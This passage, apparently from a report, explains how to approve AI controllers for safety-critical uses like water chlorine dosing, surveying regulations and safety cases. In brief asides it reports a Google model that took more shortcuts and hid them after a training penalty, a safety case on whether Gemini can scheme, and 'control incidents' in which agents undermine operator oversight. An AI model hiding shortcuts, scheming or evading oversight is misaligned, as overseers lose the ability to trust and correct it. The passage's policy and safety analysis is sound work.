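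Sometimes investigators won't find the cause of a failure, and aviation has a precedent for returning a machine to service anyway. In January 2013 the FAA grounded Boeing's 787 after batteries on two aircraft overheated, and investigators couldn't establish what had started the overheating. Boeing listed about 80 possible causes, redesigned the battery to guard against them, and put it in a steel box that vents smoke outside the aircraft. The FAA let the 787 fly again in April, with the cause still unknown. When a battery cell overheated on a parked 787 in Tokyo the following January, the damage stayed inside the box.

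The FAA could accept this because the box works no matter what starts the fire. An independent guard can likewise protect against an AI failure whose cause is unknown, provided it covers that kind of failure. How much the company has to know about the cause should therefore depend on whether there is such a guard and how much harm a failure could do.

| Possible harm | Cause found and removed | Cause unknown |
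|---|---|---|
| Injury, with no independent guard | Return after regression tests and a shadow run through the conditions that triggered the failure | Keep the AI out of control and go back to manual dosing |
| Injury, with an independent guard | Return after regression tests, and count how often the guard acts | Return only after retesting the guard, in a narrower envelope and with a stop rule |
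| No injury | Return after regression tests | Return with a check aimed at this failure |

An older version of the AI is a safe alternative only if it doesn't have the same fault, which is hard to know when the cause is unknown.

The company also has to count an unexplained failure in its failure rate. With both the alarm and the interlock, it needed 30 plant-years without a dangerous order to claim that the AI gives at most one every ten years. If the AI gives one unexplained dangerous order in that time, the company needs about 47 plant-years in total, with no second dangerous order. The extra 17 plant-years would take its 43 plants about five months of shadow running. If the engineers find the fault and retrain the model, the new version starts from zero and needs 30 plant-years, or about eight months.

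This looks like a reward for not finding the cause, but a company that doesn't know the trigger needs the narrower envelope as well as the extra months. The arithmetic holds only if dangerous orders arrive at random and at a steady rate. Without knowing the trigger, the company can't rule out that it depends on a particular kind of storm, which all 43 plants could meet in the same week.

OpenAI has used parts of this approach with its own agents. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't covered. The company built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited access. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, after the attack on Hugging Face it also held back one large training run until August 28,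 when new safety and security requirements were in place.

OpenAI also expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a warning is false. A water company should copy this rule because it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. However, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

An employer that rents its drafting assistant can rarely find the cause of a fault, because the provider has the model, the training data and most of the records. The employer can keep a file of requests that went wrong, run them again after each update and ask the provider what changed. If the assistant starts to invent references and the provider can't explain why, the office can still use it for letters in which someone looks up every reference, since that check doesn't depend on knowing the cause.

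## What do regulators require before AI controls aircraft, machines or infrastructure?

After the FAA grounded the 787, no airline could fly it again until the agency agreed. The American limit on chlorine in drinking water can't keep a bad controller out of service, because it caps the yearly average at 4 milligrams per litre, whether a person or a program sets the dose. A plant would meet the cap even if its water held 1 milligram per litre on 364 days and 50 on the other day, since the average would be about 1.1.

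Regulators and standards bodies have begun to write rules for the AI itself. The European Union has a Machinery Regulation and an AI Act, which puts duties on "high-risk" systems. EASA has proposed rules for aviation, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already authorises medical devices that contain AI. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published advice on AI in safety functions in their report TR 5469. CISA and NIST have written advice for infrastructure owners and AI agent developers.

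None of these sets a maximum failure rate for AI. Older limits, such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure, still apply to an aircraft with AI on board, but nobody has officially set how much of the allowed failure rate a learned model may account for.

| Regime | Covers | Needed before use | After a change | Incidents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposal | AI that assists or works with people in aviation | Risk assessment, representative data, tests across the operating envelope | Documented update, no learning in service | Monitoring and traceable records | Draft |
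| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Includes safety components in water, gas, heating, electricity and road traffic | Risk management, data checks, logs, human oversight, "appropriate" accuracy | New assessment after a substantial modification | Report within 15 days, or 2 for serious disruption of infrastructure | Binding from December 2027 (August 2028 for AI in regulated products) |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines and their safety components | Outside assessment of "self-evolving" safety functions | Risk assessment by whoever modifies the machine | Manufacturer reports dangerous products | Binding from January 2027 |
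| FDA | Medical devices | Evidence of safety and effectiveness | New application, unless an agreed plan covers the change | Deaths and serious injuries, usually within 30 days | Binding |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in or near safety functions | Analysis of the technology and its role | General advice | None | Voluntary |
| CISA's guidance | AI in operational technology | Staged tests and a fallback without AI | Validation before deployment | Response plan | Voluntary |
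| NIST's infrastructure profile | AI in all critical infrastructure | To come | To come | To come | Planned, voluntary |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | AI agents in training and evaluation | Risk assessment that leaders accept | Proof of containment before a restart | Voluntary reports, including near misses | Voluntary |

### Aviation limits what the AI may do

EASA sorts AI by how much it does without a person. A Level 0 system gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. A Level 1 system helps a person decide, as the Tucson model did when it suggested air settings. A Level 2 system acts under a person's oversight, and a Level 3 system may act with little or no human intervention. K-water's dosing system would be at Level 2 or 3, depending on how closely its operators watch it.

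EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They cover only Levels 1 and 2 and only supervised and unsupervised machine learning, in which a model learns from collected data. Rules for reinforcement learning and generative AI will come later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. An LLM in the cockpit would therefore fall outside the proposal for now.

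Within that scope, a developer would have to define the operational domain (aviation's term for the operating envelope) and show that the training and test data represent it. More importantly, EASA told Halldale that it would initially limit how critical a function the AI may perform, and that it wouldn't let safety-related AI learn while in service. Engineers would retrain the model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process.

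The limit on criticality partly makes up for the missing failure rate, because EASA has less need to know how often a learned system fails if its failures can do only modest harm. Learning in service is banned because a model that changed after testing would be a new, untested system. But the ban also means that a model whose surroundings change will keep making the same mistakes until engineers can test and approve an update. An AI that controls chlorine dosing for water from a changing river would need a fallback during that delay, such as manual dosing.

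In June 2026 EASA issued a concept paper that extends its earlier thinking to reinforcement learning and Level 3, including operations in which the human user may be "either remotely present, or not present" (EASA, 2026). The paper is guidance rather than a proposed rule, and comments on it closed in August. Binding rules are further off. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA still had to answer the comments on its November proposal, and that a second proposal would fit the general rules to each part of aviation.

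Aircraft makers don't have to wait for all this, because a regulator can write special conditions for a single design with an unusual feature. EASA is already doing so for AI. Its AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency might certify an AI system for detecting other aircraft early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect to approve higher-level systems, at Level 2 or at Level 3 with a human override, before 2035.

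EASA also has a rule of thumb for AI that isn't installed on aircraft, such as a program that helps an engineer write a maintenance procedure. The tool may need no approval of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, EASA wants tool qualification, which is proof that the tool can be trusted, and the standard of proof rises with the risk. The same test would be sensible for the office drafting assistant. But the physicians who approved a computer's wrong diagnoses were also checking its output, so a company that claims the exemption should have to show how many errors its checkers catch.

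### Europe's high-risk duties have moved

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed the AI Act's duties for AI in infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed duties for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety laws, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

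The Act covers AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The amendments redefine "safety component" to include any AI whose failure would endanger health, whatever else it is for. They exclude AI that a company uses solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation, with no bearing on safety. A chlorine controller would count even if its vendor described it as performance optimisation because it lowers chemical costs, since too weak a dose would endanger health.

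An explanatory recital in the original Act describes safety components in infrastructure as systems that protect it but aren't needed to run it. A vendor could therefore argue that the dosing AI isn't a safety component, because it runs the plant and only the interlock protects it. That argument probably shouldn't succeed, since it would leave the more dangerous of the two systems outside the law, but a company would be wise to settle the question with its regulator before buying.

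The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its data, keep logs, write technical documentation and design for human oversight. The provider must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for which the Act sets no minimum, and declare that level in the instructions. For AI in infrastructure, the provider assesses the system itself, with no outside body involved. The vendor of the chlorine AI would therefore choose the accuracy measure, decide what level is appropriate, and certify that its product reaches it.

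The oversight duty explicitly requires the provider to help supervisors stay aware of automation bias, but awareness is a weak protection. In the Pakistani trial, bad advice lowered physicians' scores even though they had trained in using AI critically.

The amendments also exempt many systems that are already running. If a private water company installs its AI in November 2027, the duties won't apply until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of design changes. The rule avoids forcing every owner to rebuild at once, but it rewards companies that install early. It is unclear whether yearly retraining on new storm data, which can change the AI's behaviour a good deal, would count as a significant design change.

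Machines come under a different law, the EU's Machinery Regulation. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace-safety agency, it applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning", according to a European Parliament summary. A camera that learned to recognise hands and stops a saw when it detects one could be such a component. A water plant's interlock could also be one if the company replaced its fixed limit with a learned one.

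Lawyers and engineers can reasonably disagree about what "self-evolving" means. On an ordinary reading, it describes a system that still changes after it leaves the factory, which excludes a model frozen after training. The certification company Intertek (2025) argues that frozen models count as well, because their evolution happened during training and shows in how they operate. Intertek sells assessments, so it gains from the broad reading, but it has a point, since a frozen network is just as hard to review by reading it as one that is still learning. The narrow reading would also let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by freezing the model, which good practice requires anyway.

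The Machinery Regulation requires such machines to stay within their defined task and space, record their safety-related decisions, and let people correct them at any time. The AI Act's high-risk duties would also have applied, but the amendments instead require the European Commission to add equivalent rules to the machinery legislation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Assessors will therefore have to judge learned safety components for about 18 months before those rules apply. The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that anyone who modifies a machine will also have to assess the risk, so the duty can fall on a factory that adds AI to an old press.

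### How close the AI is to the safety function

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, sorts AI in two ways, first by technology. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review with existing safety standards. Class II covers AI that doesn't fit those standards, but engineers can identify additional methods that would give enough confidence in it. For class III, nobody knows of a sufficient set of methods. A small neural network that sets a dose, whose limits engineers can prove, is probably in class II. An LLM that chose the dose would surely be in class III.

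The second way is by the part the AI plays in the safety function.

| Level | What the AI does | Example at the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions inside a safety function | A learned model decides when to close the outlet |
| A2 | Works inside a safety system but makes no such decisions | A model checks whether the interlock's sensor is drifting |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety function | An AI writes the interlock's code, or suggests tests for it |
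| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it | The dosing AI gives orders that the interlock may have to stop |
| D | Stays outside, with enough separation that it can't affect it | An AI forecasts how much chlorine to buy |

If the water company keeps the AI at level C in this table, with a conventional interlock, engineers can assess the interlock by ordinary methods. They still have to estimate how often the AI will trigger it, as in the risk budget. Level B is easy to overlook because an interlock with no AI in it can still contain an AI's mistake if a coding assistant wrote its program and nobody checked it thoroughly.

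TR 5469 is advisory. ISO and the IEC have been drafting a successor, the TS 22440 series, which would turn the advice into requirements, with separate parts for guidance and worked examples. Until the series is final, a designer who wants to claim that a learned safety function meets a SIL has no international AI standard to cite.

The car industry already has a published document on AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800. Slides from the consultancy Critical Systems Labs quote it as stating that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would make the remaining risk of AI acceptably low. ISO/PAS 8800 helps each project build its own argument that its AI is safe. This leaves a regulator to judge every argument separately, and two carmakers could meet the standard with quite different amounts of evidence.

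### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has gone furthest in dealing with updates. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a new device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one, and the risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

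Suppose a heart monitor uses AI to spot irregular rhythms. The plan might allow yearly retraining on recordings from more hospitals, as long as the new version finds at least 95% of the irregular rhythms in a test set that the developers never train on. If the plan covered only adults, the manufacturer would have to apply again to use the monitor on children.

Such a plan does contain a numeric threshold for AI, but the manufacturer proposes it and it applies to only one product. The threshold is a test score, which differs from a failure rate in service because, for example, the test set may not resemble the next hospital's patients. Still, the FDA sees the threshold before the manufacturer knows the result, which makes a disappointing test harder to explain away, as a stop rule does in a limited release.

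Similarly, the AI Act doesn't require a new assessment when a system that keeps learning after release changes in ways the provider planned and documented in the first assessment. A water regulator could also use this approach. The company's plan might allow retraining on each year's storms if the new model does at least as well on every past storm, and require new approval for a new sensor or a wider range of doses. But the plan has to name the tests, and a retrained model could pass them all and still do worse in conditions they don't cover.

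Nuclear regulators are stricter by default. The NRC has long let American reactor owners change a plant without prior approval only if the change passes a list of tests. One test is that the change must not make possible a malfunction with a different result from any the owner has already analysed. Adding an AI that schedules maintenance could easily pass that test, but adding a learned controller could hardly do so, because nobody can list all the ways it might go wrong. The NRC is revising many of its rules, so this one may change.

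A report published by the Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's nuclear regulator, describes AI technology as relatively immature and recommends analysing the whole system that contains the AI before analysing the AI component. This order makes sense because engineers can often limit the harm an AI could do without understanding the AI, for example with an interlock. In 2024 the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI, but they don't include a failure limit either.

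### Infrastructure runs mostly on advice

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets binding rules for American grid operators. Certified operators must staff the main control rooms, and utilities must check that changes to their most important control computers don't weaken security. These rules apply to AI as they do to any other program. They concern staffing and security, so a utility could comply with all of them while using an AI that forecasts demand badly in a heatwave.

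For American owners of water plants and most other infrastructure, guidance on AI is advisory. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners recommends testing AI in stages, with the working plant last. It advises owners to use contracts that require vendors to disclose where a product contains AI, report any sign that the AI gives improper advice, and let the operator switch it off. It also advises owners to set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to control without AI.

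CISA leaves the owner to choose those thresholds, and its worked example shows how easily an owner could choose the wrong ones. In the example, a fictional company considers an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The company's assessment gives figures for the savings in downtime (25%) and maintenance costs (15%) and for the maximum network load (80% of capacity). It gives none for the AI's mistakes, including missed failures, which are the dangerous kind. The company requires only that false alarms be "rare" and detection be "reliable", and the only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early.

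An owner would struggle to find a standard to fill this gap. CISA notes that international technical standards for AI are aimed mostly at office computing rather than industrial equipment. In May, CISA (2026) and partners in four other countries added guidance on adopting AI agents, which is also advisory.

NIST may eventually be more specific. In April 2026 it announced a profile of its AI risk framework for critical infrastructure, meaning a version that adapts the general advice to one field. The concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), is a couple of pages long and is open for comment. It lists needs such as predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and rigorous testing, and gives examples such as robots with simple backup controllers. It promises "measurable steps" but proposes no measurements yet, so an owner can't test anything against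 it.

### Who hears about failures

After an accident, a regulator needs to know what happened and how often it nearly happened before. The AI Act will require providers to report serious incidents within 15 days, within 10 if someone dies, and within 2 if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption. American grid operators have about a day to report a large loss of power and an hour to report a serious cyberattack. A bad AI forecast is not in itself a cyberattack, so if an operator corrects it before it causes an outage, the regulator may never hear of it.

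Several companies told NIST that the old definitions don't fit AI agents. Anthropic and Microsoft said the federal definition of an incident doesn't properly cover an agent that causes harm in a system it has permission to be in, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices with a new definition, for an "SI control incident". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which is what the US government now calls AI.

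The National Law Review explains that a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine its operator's limits or oversight. If an attacker tricks the agent into misbehaving, its actions count as instructed under the practices, so the attack isn't in itself a control incident. The agencies also define a near miss, and they ask developers to report both incidents and near misses.

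The advice on recovery closely matches what engineers do after other failures. Developers should rebuild the system from versions they have verified, replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it, and document the decision to restart and the remaining risk they accept. A recommendation specific to learned systems is that, if the incident happened in training, developers should avoid a recovery that rewards the behaviour or teaches the model to hide it. For example, after an accidental penalty at Google, a model took more shortcuts without mentioning them.

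These practices would have suited the attack on Hugging Face, but they don't cover the chlorine AI's most likely failures. A dosing model that misreads muddy water and sets a weak dose is doing its assigned job badly, which is a malfunction and not a control incident. NIST knows about the gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may add a second part to its main incident guide, covering misuse, malfunction and unintended harm.

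Even with better definitions, a rising count of voluntary incident reports would be hard to interpret. If only the more conscientious AI developers report, and nobody reports how many hours their agents ran, the rise could mean worse agents, more agents or more honest reporting. Outsiders could compare Waymo with human drivers because crash reports are compulsory and Waymo also publishes its mileage.

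Outside audits, which the October practices recommend, could supply some of what the reports leave out. But the practices are voluntary and meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, so a vendor selling a small dosing model to a water company has little reason to follow them.

### Paperwork and numbers

Researchers at George Mason University studied 292 AI policy documents and found that paperwork substitutes for engineering. The rules above partly support that criticism. A vendor can satisfy much of the AI Act by documenting a process, and most American guidance for infrastructure calls for owners to establish and review policies.

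Aviation gives some support for relying on paperwork, since its regulators also judge software by its documents and airliners have a very good safety record. But those documents include tests of the software itself, which a reviewer can rerun. A risk policy for an AI that controls chlorine dosing can be complete and up to date even if nobody has tested the AI on data from a past storm. Regulators could keep requiring the documents and also require each one to include a test result that an outsider could reproduce.

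In its filing to NIST, Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs AI that is 99.9 to 99.999% reliable, which is far better than today's agents manage, according to the Technology Policy Institute. No agency has adopted this proposal, but an owner could test a system against it. By the zero-failure rule, showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure, and 99.999% takes about 300,000.

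Even at 99.999% reliability, the chlorine AI would set roughly one wrong dose a year. A regulator that adopted Princeton's range would also have to decide which wrong doses count as failures and whether the figure applies to the AI alone or to the plant with its interlock working.

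## How is the evidence combined into a decision to approve?

After a water company tests its dosing AI, its interlock and its operators, someone has to decide whether the combined results justify switching the AI on. Engineers in many dangerous industries write that reasoning down as a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

British industries adopted safety cases largely because of disasters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, and regulations from 1992 require one for offshore oil and gas installations (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). The railway standard EN 50129 and the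 car standard ISO 26262 also require one (Hobbs, 2015, *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*).

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Koopman (2021) illustrates the idea with a self-driving car. The claim is that the car avoids pedestrians, and the argument is that it detects them and manoeuvres to avoid them. That argument splits the claim into smaller ones: the car detects pedestrians, steers around the ones it has detected, and stops if it can't steer around them. Tests, analysis and simulations then support each smaller claim. Engineers often draw this structure as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation.

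The argument needs as much checking as the evidence. Suppose the car detected every pedestrian in 10,000 tests, and all the pedestrians were adults. The results are sound, but they support the claim only if children look enough like adults for the car's software to detect them. Hawkins calls this kind of doubt undercutting because it concerns whether the evidence supports the claim. A rebuttal is evidence against the claim itself, such as a record of the car hitting a pedestrian.

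A safety case also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues recommend writing a similar document, a "reliability case", before an AI system gets more autonomy, and they treat its evidence as out of date once the model, the documents it draws on or its connected tools change. Hawkins adds two other triggers, evidence against a claim and a change in how the owner uses the system, such as running it for longer hours. He suggests restricting or even stopping the system while engineers work out whether the argument still holds.

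### Safety cases for learned systems

Reviewers cannot trace a requirement to specific code in a learned model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method, developed at the University of York, that lets them trace requirements through data and tests instead. Its six stages run from defining the model's job to putting it into service. At the water plant, a requirement to cope with floods would lead to a requirement for flood records, then to the records themselves, then to tests on floods that the model never trained on.

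*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the whole AMLAS method to a component that detects pedestrians and triggers a car's emergency brakes. The method calls for 34 pieces of evidence for a single component. Evidence is harder to trace for a model that learns by trial and error. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) points out that the model's reward affects which situations it explores, so engineers can't review its data separately from its training.

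UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its publisher, Underwriters Laboratories, says it sets no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk. An independent assessor has to check the case but may work for the developer, and the developer doesn't have to show the case to anyone outside the company, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by one of the standard's main contributors. Conforming to UL 4600 therefore shows that a company has a reasonably complete argument that its vehicle is safe, but a regulator or customer would still have to ask what level of risk the argument supports.

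Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have recently begun to write safety cases too. Many of these cases rest on the model's inability to cause the harm in question. In 2025 Google DeepMind published such a case for Gemini 2.5, arguing that the model couldn't scheme, or secretly work against its developers. Inability arguments weaken as models become more capable, so they are likely to stop holding much sooner than arguments that rest on a guard.

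*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers couldn't tell whether the case had influenced the decision to release Gemini or was only research. Feakins and colleagues find a similar problem in much of the work on frontier safety cases, which starts after the model is finished. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, not just because they pass final tests. At the water plant, starting early would also save money, because engineers can add a separate sensor for the interlock cheaply while the system is still on paper, but adding one later may mean closing the plant.

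### A case for the water plant

The outline below uses the figures from the earlier calculations for the AI, the interlock and the operators.

- Top claim: the dosing AI causes at most one chlorine overdose in 20,000 years at this plant, as long as the river stays within the range the company has tested.
  - AI system: it gives at most one dangerous order in ten years.
    - Evidence: 30 plant-years of shadow running without a dangerous order, all on this version, plus simulations and replays of storms kept out of the training data.
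  - Guard: the interlock misses at most 1 dangerous order in 200.
    - Evidence: 600 bench trials without a miss, a yearly test at the plant and a review of the design.
  - Operators: they miss at most 1 alarm in 10.
    - Evidence: 30 drills without a miss, unannounced and with every alarm a real fault would set off.
  - Change control: nobody alters the model, the sensors or the interlock's limit without reopening the case.
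    - Evidence: version records from the controller, signed approvals and a log of every interlock bypass.

Multiplying the first three sub-claims gives one overdose in 20,000 years, but the multiplication is the weakest step because of common-cause failures. If a shared cause disabled the alarm and the interlock together for 1 dangerous order in 2,000, the overdose rate would double. Testing can't realistically rule that out, because the zero-failure rule would require 6,000 trials of both protections together, or about 115 years at one drill a week. The company has to rely on keeping the two protections separate, down to their power supplies.

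Most of the other claims are easier to check once the AI is in service. Suppose the company claims that the AI gives one dangerous order in ten years at each plant. Its 43 plants together should then see about four a year. If the claim were true, ten or more in a year would happen only about once in 80 years, so the company should treat such a year as evidence against it. No single plant would see enough dangerous orders to notice the problem. Koopman calls measurements like this yearly count safety performance indicators.

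The outline above also omits a hazard, because it covers only overdoses and a weak dose can make people ill too. A complete case would need a second set of claims for weak doses, with its own target and probably its own guard. Hawkins found a similar gap when he looked for objections to a case for an insulin pump. Its list of hazards included infection and blood sugar that was too high or too low, but left out allergic reactions to the pump's materials.

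Hawkins wants the people who write a case to list objections at every step, and gives five ways to respond to an objection. This is how those responses could work at the plant.

| Objection | Type of response | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| The shadow run included no big flood | Change the system or the argument | Gives operators control when the water is cloudier than any in the run |
| The plant may not match its drawings | Show why people can trust the drawings | Has an engineer from outside the project trace the sensor wiring |
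| Operators may bypass the interlock in storms | Add a claim about how people run the plant | Trains supervisors to approve each bypass and audits the log |
| The AI may fail in a way nobody listed | Monitor for it | Counts dangerous orders at all 43 plants |
| A hacker could raise the interlock's limit | Rebut the objection | Shows that the limit is a physical setting with no network connection |

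The company should keep the objections on file after dealing with them. A later engineer may want to connect the interlock to the network for convenience, and could learn from the file why that would invalidate the case for approval.

### When the model changes

Suppose the company retrains the model on the past year's storms. Some of the evidence survives the update.

| Evidence | After retraining | Reason |
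|---|---|---|
| Shadow-run record | Start again from zero | The new version may fail where the old one didn't |
| Simulations and storm replays | Run them all again | They are cheap, and they may expose faults that retraining added |
| Interlock trials | Keep | The interlock hasn't changed |
| Operator drills | Keep, unless the AI's mistakes look different | Operators who practised on sudden jumps may miss a dose that creeps up |
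| Separation of the protections | Check again | The new version may use a reading from the interlock's sensor |

The guard therefore saves work at every update as well as at the first approval. The AI's own record takes the longest to replace, about eight months across the 43 plants. The old version can stay in service during that time, since its case still holds unless somebody has found a dangerous fault in it. If the company retrains every year, though, the newest training data for the model in service will always be 8 to 20 months old.

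Feakins and colleagues use the term "risk owner" for the person who decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more to reduce it. At the water company, that should be a named manager who answers for the safety of the water and whose budget doesn't depend on the AI's savings. The manager could approve retraining within limits agreed in advance by the regulator, much as the FDA agrees change plans for medical devices. Anything outside those limits would go back to the regulator. For AI that changes itself, Pan and colleagues would require a version number and independent tests for each change, and a person to confirm the important ones.

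The risk owner may want a single probability that the whole case is right, and some researchers have proposed ways to calculate one. NASA researchers reviewed the idea and knew of little evidence that any of these methods would give trustworthy results. Approval remains a judgement, and the case helps mainly by showing the risk owner which assumptions matter most.

### The Nimrod review

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in an area that had no automatic fire suppression. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, but the people who wrote it had missed the danger.

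The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official report on the accident. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes a passage describing the safety case as "a lamentable job from start to finish" that took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the work to the manufacturer, BAE Systems. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that 40% of the risks were not properly dealt with, including the fatal one, and that few people at the Nimrod's base knew the safety case existed. According to the report's summary, reposted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems deliberately didn't tell its customer how many hazards it had left open.

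The Nimrod had already been flying for decades when its safety case was written. The decision to fly it did not depend on the case, and a finding that it was unsafe would have been very awkward. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached, usually arises in situations like this. Haddon-Cave found that people writing military safety cases generally argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. A water company would be in the same position if it wrote the safety case months after installing the AI.

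Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. He wanted them to be short, to involve the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and to be renamed "risk cases". The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to MAA (2014), a presentation by Britain's Military Aviation Authority.

Listing objections helps reduce confirmation bias, but the people who write a case choose which objections to list. Hobbs reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write a case free of this bias. Someone else therefore has to challenge the case. METR (2026) did this with a risk report in which Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR used unpublished material from Anthropic and concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

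A company can still avoid this kind of challenge if the review is optional. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. It attributed the increase to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A safety case is supposed to make people revise their ratings after bad news. But Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report.

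*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes graded "AI Assurance Levels" for outside audits, so that readers can tell how deeply an auditor looked. A water regulator could use a similar scale. At the lowest level, the auditor would read the safety case. At the next, the auditor would rerun the storm replays on the plant's own model. At the highest, the auditor would also inspect the sensors and watch an unannounced drill. Auditors who only read the documents would repeat a mistake described at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector complained that auditors chased paper trails without checking what was happening on the ground.

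### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Nobody has shown that safety cases work. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins of the University of York, where much of the method was developed, reviewed the research and found the evidence poor. Most of it consists of interviews and success stories from big projects.

Supporters and critics of safety cases both cite offshore oil. Zotov's *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (2021) says that major accidents used to recur in the North Sea and stopped after safety cases became compulsory. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, wrote in 2011 that some industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates, and gave offshore oil as her example. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". Neither comparison is strong evidence, because platforms and their equipment also changed after Piper Alpha, and drilling for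 oil at sea would be more dangerous than most work under any system of regulation.

A fair test would compare similar plants that differ only in whether they have a safety case. Habli and colleagues think companies are unlikely to pay for that, because they would have to do expensive safety work twice. They also note that most other safety methods lack good evidence too, so the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives. Researchers could test part of this cheaply by planting mistakes in a safety case and counting how many reviewers find.

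### Safety case or checklist

The main alternative is a fixed checklist. A regulator lists what every system must have, and an inspector checks each item. A small company can follow a checklist without hiring specialists, and an inspector can use it to compare one plant with another. A checklist also leaves less room for clever arguments. An inspector whose list required fire suppression wherever fuel lines run near hot pipes might have found the Nimrod's fault in an afternoon.

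But somebody has to know what to put on the list, and that knowledge usually comes from years of accidents with similar equipment. Engineers have it for relief valves, pumps and interlocks, so a checklist suits those, but they don't have it for learned dosing models. A checklist written for these models today would probably omit some of the ways they fail, and a company could meet every item and still run a dangerous plant. A safety case is the better choice here because it requires the company to explain why its own model is safe on its own river.

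The office drafting assistant is at the other end of the scale. Its mistakes do limited harm and an employer can count them directly, so a full safety case would be wasted effort. A short checklist and a sample of marked drafts would be enough for ordinary letters.

For the water plant, a regulator could combine the two methods by requiring a safety case and a few fixed items that no argument can remove. The interlock must have its own sensor, the stop button must work without relying on the AI, and someone who can set the dose by hand must always be on duty. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) partly combines the methods too, since it lists topics that a vehicle's safety case has to consider. It describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", so a company that has covered every topic still has to look for hazards that aren't on the list.

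## How reliable is AI at the work employees must do with it?

Many employers no longer let employees ignore the office's AI drafting assistant and write letters themselves, even if they distrust it. Dealing with its mistakes is now part of the job, so employees need to know how often to expect them.

### How far AI use has become compulsory

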